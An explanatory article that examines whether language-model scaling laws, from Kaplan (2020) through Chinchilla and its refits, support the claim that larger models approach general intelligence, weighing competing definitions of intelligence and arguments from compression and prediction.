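# Whether scaling laws imply that large language models approach general intelligence

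## Scaling laws and the argument drawn from them

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as the model, its training data and its training computation grow. Researchers obtain it by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the formula describes error in predicting text, and the curves are smooth over a very wide range of sizes. Developers use them to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on.

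Some researchers go further and conclude from the same curves that large enough language models are moving toward general intelligence. On this general-ability reading, falling error reflects growing abilities that carry over to new kinds of task. Others hold a coverage reading, on which falling error reflects fuller coverage of the training data, so a model's abilities extend about as far as the data do. Both sides can accept every published curve while disagreeing about what the falling error reflects.

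### Tokens, pretraining and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. No one has to label the text, because the correct answers are already in it. In post-training, developers then use instructions, examples or rewards to shape how the model acts. The scaling laws below concern only pretraining.

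Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Researchers average this over many tokens of text that was not in the model's training data. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens.

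Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so a comma has the same weight as a word that is crucial to a proof or a plot.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. When neither data nor computation held the model back, loss depended on the number of parameters N like this:

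L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The team found similar power laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for optimally allocated training computation, with an exponent of 0.050. These exponents are so small that even halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

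The regularity of the results impressed people. The trend for computation held across eight orders of magnitude, and the trend for parameters held across six. At a given parameter count, even large differences in the network's depth and width changed the loss by only a few per cent. The team also tested models on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web, none of which they had used for training. Loss on these texts was a little higher than on text like the training data, but the two fell in parallel. This is a modest form of transfer, since the task was still to predict the next token and the texts were still ordinary prose.

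A pure power law predicts that loss will fall toward zero, which is impossible for real text, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that their trends must level off at some point. They estimated where two of their laws would contradict each other. At about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take an order of magnitude, and a loss of about 1.7 nats, the law for computation would begin to predict a lower loss than the law for data allows. They also wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

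### The formula of 2022 and a worked example

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula with an explicit floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

- L is the loss in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
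- 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the loss of an ideal predictor.
- 406.4 / N^0.34 is the penalty for finite size: even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The constant 406.4 sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent 0.34 how fast it shrinks.
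- 410.7 / D^0.28 is the corresponding penalty for training on a finite sample of text in a finite number of steps.

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens therefore needs about 100 times as much computation as one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

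| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

(The totals use unrounded penalties.) A hundredfold increase in computation reduces the loss by six per cent, from 1.94 nats to 1.81, which is equivalent to going from a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.1. Because the floor is equivalent to 5.4 tokens, this reduction is also half of all the loss that scale could ever remove. Neither figure measures what the model can do at 1.81 nats that it could not do at 1.94.

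The smaller model in the table has the dimensions of a real one, Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their analysis. The 2020 laws had implied that a tenfold increase in the computing budget should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow about equally. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier work's training schedule, which put runs on less data at a disadvantage, and noted that the earlier models were mostly much smaller. They trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 nats for Gopher, slightly worse than for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did perform better on every collection of text in a standard test set. The team warned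 that Chinchilla's larger training set might have contained more of the test text. They also had only these two runs at large scale.

Two years later, the second paper still found that loss falls with scale but gave very different advice about how to allocate a compute budget.

### How firm the constants are

Later work has shifted the constants too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the same formula again. They got

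L = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The original optimisation routine had stopped too early, as members of the Hoffmann team later confirmed, and rounding in the published exponents further worsened the fit. With the new constants, the predicted loss in the worked example falls from 1.97 to 1.89 nats. The new floor is about 0.13 nats higher than the old one, which is about as much as the old formula predicted the hundredfold increase would remove. The old prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is just below the new floor. Any argument based on how much loss is left to remove depends on the floor, which is the least certain number in the formula.

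The recommendation to increase model size and training data together has held up better. The re-fitted formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, while their published constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the original paper was ambiguous about how it counted parameters, but that three ways of counting them give the same key results.

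The floor also depends on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same formula and estimates the floor at about 1.37 nats for the Cosmopedia collection and about 2.40 for RedPajama. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that some of their constants depended on how text is split into tokens and had no fundamental meaning. Losses are therefore comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

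Scaling curves that fit the same data about equally well can give very different predictions when extrapolated. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fit the measured losses at least as well as the one from the standard fitting procedure. They then extrapolated these curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most and least optimistic curves. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure does not find the best fit. But on synthetic data, the predictions of two curves that were both within one per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Such differences are hard to avoid when the curve is nearly flat, because a small difference in predicted loss then corresponds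 to a very large difference in computation.

Even the form of the equation remains open. *Skaling* (2026) combines model size and data differently and, on one set of runs, cuts the error within the measured range by nearly half. These uncertainties cast little doubt on the direction of the trend, but a forecast of a specific loss at a budget far beyond the runs used to fit the equation should have wide error bars.

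### From falling loss to general intelligence

The idea that scale might be enough is older than these formulas. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision. He was describing which methods win in the long run, and gave no reason to think that next-token prediction in particular would lead to general intelligence.

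Gwern Branwen supplied that step in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written in response to GPT-3. This OpenAI model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Branwen had expected the curves to bend by about that size, but they had not. GPT-3 could also pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its input, although nobody had trained it to do so. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In a weak version, which Branwen attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, very large models also matter, but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece.

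The strong version rests on the idea that a model would have to understand what human writing is about to predict it well enough. Branwen called this logically impeccable but never found it convincing by itself, because the model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's results changed his mind, and two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis had held up.

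In the essay, Branwen projected how far the loss would fall with about a thousand times more computation. He wrote that he did not know what a model at that loss would have learned, and that he knew of nobody who did.

He says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he calculated GPT-2's figure in bits, while the formula that gives 1.73 uses nats. With both in nats, the loss falls by a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. His projection for the larger model, 1.24 nats, comes from a power law with no floor. The 2022 formula could never give a loss that low, but the two formulas describe different text, so their results cannot be compared directly.

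### The argument in four premises

Written out, the inference from scaling laws to general intelligence has four premises.

1. Loss keeps falling as models, data and training computation grow.
2. Lower loss brings better performance on tasks.
3. The gains are broad and reach tasks that training did not emphasise.
4. Continued far enough, at a cost that somebody can meet, this amounts to general intelligence.

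The scaling laws cover only premise 1, and only for the range of sizes that researchers have measured and for text like the training text. Applying premise 1 beyond that range is extrapolation. The extrapolation may well be sound, since GPT-3 and Chinchilla both lay outside the range of earlier fits and performed about as predicted, but each such result confirms the trend only up to the size tested.

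Premise 2 needs evidence of its own. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left for future work the question of whether improvement in loss carries over to relevant language tasks. They also thought that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. The scaling laws for loss don't give test scores, so *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt to forecast the scores of GPT-3's successors, had to start from measured scores. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher gives premise 2 some support. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. However, Hoffmann and colleagues also report that Chinchilla did worse in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

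An average can rise in that way while the gains stay close to what the training text covers well, so premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. The coverage reading differs from the general-ability reading on this point. Someone who holds the coverage reading can accept premises 1 and 2 and expect scores to keep rising where the data are rich, but they deny that scores will keep rising where the data are thin.

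Premise 4 combines a claim about where scaling leads with a claim about how much scaling anyone can afford. In the limit of infinite model size and data, the 2022 formula describes an ideal predictor of one kind of text. The formula doesn't settle whether such a predictor would be generally intelligent, and real developers will stop short of that limit. Neither law specifies a loss at which general intelligence begins, so anyone who asserts premise 4 needs a definition of general intelligence from another source.

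## Deciding what would count as general intelligence

The choice of definition can settle premise 4 before anyone looks at a scaling curve. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current models are already AGI (artificial general intelligence) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper judged this claim under several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on human ability tests or learning efficiency, and it remained undecided under economic definitions because there was no evidence on whether the systems replace workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts carry little weight, but they show how the same facts can lead to different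 answers.

Whether falling loss shows progress toward general intelligence depends on the definition. If loss is part of what the definition measures, lower loss is automatically progress. If lower loss only tends to accompany what the definition measures, it is evidence of progress. Otherwise, it has no bearing on the question.

### Success across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed the most abstract of the well-known definitions. For Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

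Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
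- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

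Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very well in one environment and badly in nearly all the others, so its total is very low. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call building a practical test from it "not straightforward". The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K, so changing the language can change how two agents rank. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

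Text prediction could be one of the environments, with more reward for giving a higher probability to the token that comes next. Lower loss would then by definition raise Υ, other things being equal, but only by a minuscule amount. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe (about 125 characters) has a weight below 10⁻³⁰⁰, and the process that produces human writing surely takes far more bits to describe. A model that did nothing except predict text would therefore have a very low Υ, as Deep Blue does.

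Under this definition, falling loss therefore matters mainly as evidence, and only if learning to predict text also helps a model earn reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter discussed a closely related proposal to test machines by how well they compress text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. They accepted that extremely good compression of dialogue would imply an ability to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in written conversation, but noted the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. They preferred tests in which the agent's actions have consequences. Predicting a fixed text is not such a test, because the model's guesses do not change what comes next.

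### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring skill at all. A developer who knows the task in advance can buy almost any level of skill, either with unlimited training data or by building the relevant knowledge into the system. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it then experiences, into new skills. In outline, each task contributes

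skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Priors are the relevant information a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution differs from the simplest program that fits the training examples, given what the system already had. It is zero if that simplest program also works on the test.

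Chollet gives an example in which the shortest program that fits past data handles a new case worse than a longer program does. A learner sees that the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

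Under this definition, falling loss is never progress in itself. When loss falls because the developer added text, skill and experience both increase, so the ratio of skill to experience may not improve. A lower loss from the same text is some evidence of greater efficiency, because the model has learned more from the same experience. For example, the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.89 nats for a model with 700 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.94 nats for one with 70 billion parameters trained on the same tokens. This evidence is weak, however, because the test text resembles the training text and so the generalisation difficulty is low.

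GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples is hard to score with the formula. If the learner is the finished model, the examples are its only experience and it looks very efficient. But everything relevant in its pretraining text then counts as priors, which also reduce the score. Applying the formula requires knowing how much of the solution was already in that text, and for large models that is usually what is disputed.

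Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what "general" can mean. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can do many things evolution never prepared anyone for, such as skydiving, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding short routes between a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest route. He therefore ties general intelligence to the range of tasks that matter to humans, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to put his definition into practice. He does not claim that it is the only correct definition, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency.

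### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard. To count as AGI, a system must have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as such a person and be at least as good at using them. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and an AI that scored 100 would count as AGI.

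| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
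| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's score of 57 dates from 2025, and stronger models have since succeeded it. The breakdown is more useful here than the total because it shows where lower text loss could have helped. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 came from tasks with images, video or sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not handle. Better text prediction alone would not have produced those gains. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which requires a model to remember what a user told it the day before. A model whose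 parameters stay fixed after training cannot do this on its own, however low its loss.

On this measure too, lower loss is at most evidence of progress, not progress by definition. It is plausible evidence of progress in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as areas where models benefit from vast training data. It has no bearing on memory storage or most of the speed tests. The rise from 0 to 7 in on-the-spot reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is the most interesting change for the general-ability reading, but the models also differed in post-training and in how much inference computation they could use, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of lower loss.

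The total score has well-known problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could reach a total of 90 without being able to store lasting memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also warn that developers can use a strength to hide a weakness, for example by giving a model a very long input to make up for its lack of lasting memory.

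In 2007, Legg and Hutter raised a deeper objection to giving machines tests designed for humans. These tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering test questions. The assumption is safe for people, but a computer could consist only of such programs and be useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to reword questions or use similar new ones.

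### Most economically valuable work

The fourth definition, human-level performance at most economically valuable work, is the one people associate with OpenAI. It is closest to what investors and governments care about, but "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and physical work may or may not count. Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date is 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

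Profit is a poor way to define general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Falling loss is only indirect evidence that a model meets this definition. Lower loss would have to raise task scores, the higher scores would have to carry over to complete and reliable work, and that work would have to cost less than an employee. Any of these steps can fail while loss keeps falling smoothly. But the definition doesn't depend on how the system does the work. If the training data covered most paid tasks well enough, a model could meet the definition even if the coverage reading were entirely correct. The same model might do badly on Chollet's measure, because so much of its skill would come from data.

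### Can anyone refute the scaling hypothesis?

Even with a definition of general intelligence, a claim about scaling must be falsifiable. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. (Branwen used the same terms for a different distinction.) The weak hypothesis is that a model's loss on unseen data falls as a power law in training computation. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls.

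They argue that experiments can refute the weak hypothesis, since loss might stop falling, but that it would interest few people if loss had no connection with ability. They consider the strong hypothesis more interesting but unfalsifiable in its current form, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability fails to appear, a supporter can always wait for a larger model or point to some other ability.

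The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than this suggests. Because the 2022 formula has a floor, it predicts that the curve will eventually flatten. A critic would have to show the curve flattening sooner than the formula predicts, and estimates of the floor vary across fits and text collections.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument against the strong hypothesis works because they include unpredictability in the hypothesis itself. The claim becomes refutable once someone names the ability, the loss at which it should appear and the scoring rule. For example, a researcher could predict before training that a model with a loss of 1.8 nats on a particular text collection will multiply six-digit numbers correctly nine times in ten without a calculator. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for predictions of this kind and suggest registering them in advance. The scoring rule matters because, as they note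 from earlier work, some apparently sudden gains in arithmetic disappear when a test gives credit for partly correct answers.

However, naming abilities in advance changes the hypothesis, because an ability that somebody forecast is no longer emergent in their sense. The hypothesis becomes that lower loss brings new abilities, which is all the argument from scaling laws needs. If one predicted ability failed to appear, that would refute only that forecast. To test the general claim, researchers would need to fix a list of abilities and a pass mark beforehand.

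Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do not consider another way to test it. Physicists can make a falsifiable prediction about how many atoms in a radioactive sample will decay in an hour, even though they can't predict which atom will decay next. Similarly, an independent group could write a hundred new tasks that existing models fail, and a supporter could predict that a model with a given lower loss will solve at least twenty of them, without specifying which ones.

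Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that we don't know what our tests measure in a machine, and neither method resolves this. In humans and other apes, different tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, agree well with one another, and the social life of apes explains why they would have this ability. We have no comparable explanation for language models. For this reason, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin dismiss reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 as effectively meaningless. The objection also applies to the ten-ability score, which infers general abilities from human tests. It matters little for the economic definition, which only requires that a system can do the work.

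### The two readings and what they predict

Supporters of the general-ability reading point out that a model can't store an answer for every possible text. They argue that to predict text it has never seen, it has to compress what it has read into regularities, and that the best regularities describe the people, arguments and physical events that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in an interview that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. Branwen reached a similar view after seeing GPT-3's results. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022 that "It's all about scale now!", and described the remaining work as making models bigger, safer and more efficient.

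The coverage reading explains the same success by the range of the training text, which contains so many examples of so many tasks that a model can do well by combining patterns from that text. More text leaves fewer gaps. Chollet's argument that data can produce skill supports this reading. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the scaling hypothesis, made a related complaint in March 2022, which he reprinted in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He wrote that Kaplan and colleagues had measured word prediction, which is "not tantamount to the kind of deep comprehension true AI would require". He added that scaling laws are observed trends that might stop, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably began to. By 2025, Marcus was also arguing that models which spend longer on a problem improve mostly in mathematics and coding because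 developers can generate large amounts of verified data in those fields.

Marcus is right that loss doesn't measure comprehension, though Kaplan and colleagues didn't claim that it does. But his complaint shares a weakness with the strong scaling hypothesis, because no result could prove him wrong unless he specifies what would show "genuine comprehension". He has since helped to supply a test by co-writing *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others. The failures he listed in 2025, such as Grok 3's mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling, show that those systems were unreliable, but not whether they had learned general abilities imperfectly or could only handle cases like those in their training data.

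The two readings are also a matter of degree, since a model could learn a general rule for arithmetic but rely on remembered patterns in law. Researchers can test between them only if they control for what the training data contained. Scores on many tasks might rise together and produce a general factor (a single statistical dimension behind most of the shared variation) because larger models usually also train on more text about everything.

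| What to look at | General-ability reading | Coverage reading |
|---|---|---|
| Score correlations | Scores on very different tasks rise together, even among models whose data cover those tasks equally well | Scores rise together only where the data for the tasks grow together, and separate when one task's data are held back |
| Held-out tasks | Lower loss brings gains on tasks unlike anything in training, though perhaps smaller gains than on familiar ones | Gains shrink toward nothing as tasks become less like the training data |
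| Learned rules | Models increasingly learn the rule behind the examples and can apply it beyond the range they have seen | Models learn many local shortcuts that work near the training examples and fail further away |
| Adding data | More data in one field also improves performance in distant fields | More data in one field helps there and in closely related fields, with little effect elsewhere |

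## Asking whether better prediction requires general abilities

Premises 2 and 3, that lower loss improves performance and that the gains are broad, depend on what a network has to learn to predict text. Supporters of the general-ability reading have tried to settle this before looking at any test scores. They argue that if no model could get below a certain loss without reasoning, any model below that loss must be reasoning. One version of the argument treats prediction as compression, and another treats it as answering questions.

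### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. If the model gives probability p to the token that came next, a standard coding method can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. The total number of bits for a text is the model's loss on that text in different units, so a model with a lower loss can store the same text in a smaller file.

A compressor saves space by exploiting regularities, starting with easy ones such as spelling, grammar and stock phrases. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives "2534 + 7261 =" as an example of a harder one. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, and a table of all their sums would take up far more room than a rule for addition. The next word in a conversation between two physicists may likewise depend on physics. The text comes from people who reason,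 and it describes a structured world. According to the argument, a model that has learned the easy regularities can reduce its loss further only by modelling that reasoning and the structure of that world.

Sutskever gave the argument a mathematical form in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* transcribes. He wanted to explain why training a model to predict text should help with the different tasks that people care about. Take two files, X and Y, and a very good compressor. Compressing them together should take no more space than compressing them separately:

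size(X and Y together) ≤ size(X) + size(Y)

Any saving comes from structure that the two files share. Suppose X is a collection of English novels and Y is an English message encrypted by replacing each letter of the alphabet with another. A good enough compressor would work out the key and could then use what it had found in the novels to shorten the message. For a language model, X is the pretraining text and Y is the task.

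The best possible compressor would replace a file with the shortest program that prints it. No other compressor could beat it by much, because the other compressor's code and compressed file together form a program that prints the original file. No computer can run this ideal compressor, but Sutskever regards training a neural network as a small-scale version of it, since a network can carry out simple programs and training searches among them.

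Sutskever's guarantee is that nobody could get more help with Y from X than the ideal compressor does. He added that X might be useless, for example if it were random noise. Someone who holds the coverage reading can therefore accept the mathematics and still argue that web text contains little that helps with tasks unlike anything people have written about. Real networks are also only analogous to the ideal compressor. Training finds a program that fits the text, but nobody has proved that it finds a short one.

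### Every question as text to continue

The second version starts from the fact that anyone can write a question as a text that stops just before the answer, which a perfect predictor would then supply. Many researchers believe that answering questions as well as a human is "AI-complete", meaning that a solution would also solve every other problem in AI. If so, next-word prediction is AI-complete too, and since models keep getting better at it, enough scaling should lead to AGI. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, sets out this argument in order to criticise it in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a post written when GPT-3 and ChatGPT were new.

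A commenter on the post doubted that language can express this much, arguing that nobody can describe a face well enough for a painter to reproduce it. Skalse replied that one could dictate the picture as a grid of colours. That answers the objection in principle, although some tasks then become extremely long texts.

### The lookup table

Skalse's main objection is that the argument also applies to a lookup table, which nobody would mistake for intelligence. The table stores all its training text. If a passage is stored, the table predicts the continuations that followed it, in proportion to how often each occurred. For any other passage, it gives every token equal probability. With unlimited text and memory, its loss would fall to the irreducible loss, so it would count as AGI if reaching that loss were enough.

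Real models, however, train on limited text. If a writer has on average 5.4 equally likely choices per token, which is the floor in the 2022 formula, there are about 10⁷³ typical passages of 100 tokens. The larger model in the earlier worked example trains on 1.4 × 10¹³ tokens. A table made from that text would have no entry for almost any new passage of this length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its loss on such passages would be about 10.8 nats, while the formula predicts 1.81 for the model. A table that used only the last few words would do better, but it would ignore most of the passage.

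Real models must therefore do something other than store passages. The objection still defeats any argument that relies on what happens "eventually", because the difference between a model and the table is how much text each needs. This is close to Chollet's point that skill gained from unlimited data is not a sign of intelligence.

A system can do more than look up stored answers and still not reason. Another commenter argued that, because people on the internet use logic and weigh evidence, the simplest program that predicts their text would plausibly do the same. Skalse replied that many people once thought a computer would need human-like strategy to play chess at a human level, but searching through possible moves turned out to be enough. He added that a network almost certainly does not learn the simplest program, and might instead learn a huge collection of rules of thumb that together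 produce convincing text. He compared this to a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. A random forest also improves with more data, yet few people expect a very large one to become AGI.

The deductive argument fails because, as Skalse's answers show, models might reach low loss without reasoning. Whether they actually do is a separate question that the answers don't settle. A large enough collection of rules of thumb might itself amount to general ability, depending on how well it handled cases unlike those it was learned from.

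### Better than people at prediction

Models passed human-level text prediction years ago, so the argument can't be applied simply by waiting for them to reach it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess each successive token in passages of web text. Across 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

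Language models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, not just to pick the most likely one, so a second experiment tested how well people estimate these probabilities. Its 54 participants saw a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. The participants' loss, estimated from these answers, was higher than that of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

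The second result is less secure, because some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities. Unfamiliar tokens also put participants at a disadvantage in both experiments. When the team counted only whole-word tokens, the gap in the guessing game shrank considerably. But the gap between GPT-3 and the participants was large to begin with, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it very unlikely that even the best humans could beat the larger models.

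Yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 and were better at mathematics problems than the models of that time. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one good continuation, while a predictor must give the right probability to all of them. Predicting web text also rewards very broad knowledge of names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the same point about knowledge and adds that a model could predict better than people and still plan poorly.

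This rules out human-level loss as a sign of human-level intelligence. It doesn't refute the compression argument, which concerns the last reductions in loss before the floor. A model can predict better than people on average and still predict worst the tokens that depend on reasoning. Skalse notes that a supporter of the argument can then claim that a model near the floor would answer questions as well as a person if simply asked. Alternatively, the supporter can claim only that the network would contain the parts of a general intelligence, which somebody would still have to extract. He calls the second claim much murkier, and it is also much harder to test.

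### Predicting people and going beyond them

The most likely continuation of a text may be wrong, such as a common mistake after a hard question on a web forum. Skalse applies this point to original research, where nobody has written down the answer yet. He asks why a system that learns to write unsurprising internet text should be able to design new technology or run a company. He later described this as one of the weaker arguments he knew, perhaps partly because it doesn't address what a system would have to learn to write such text.

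The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar objection with Sutskever in 2023. Sutskever answered that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. If the model has learned how ordinary people's thoughts lead to what they write, he argued, it should be able to extrapolate, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This assumes that the model has learned the causes of what people write and not just the usual results, and the two readings differ on whether it has.

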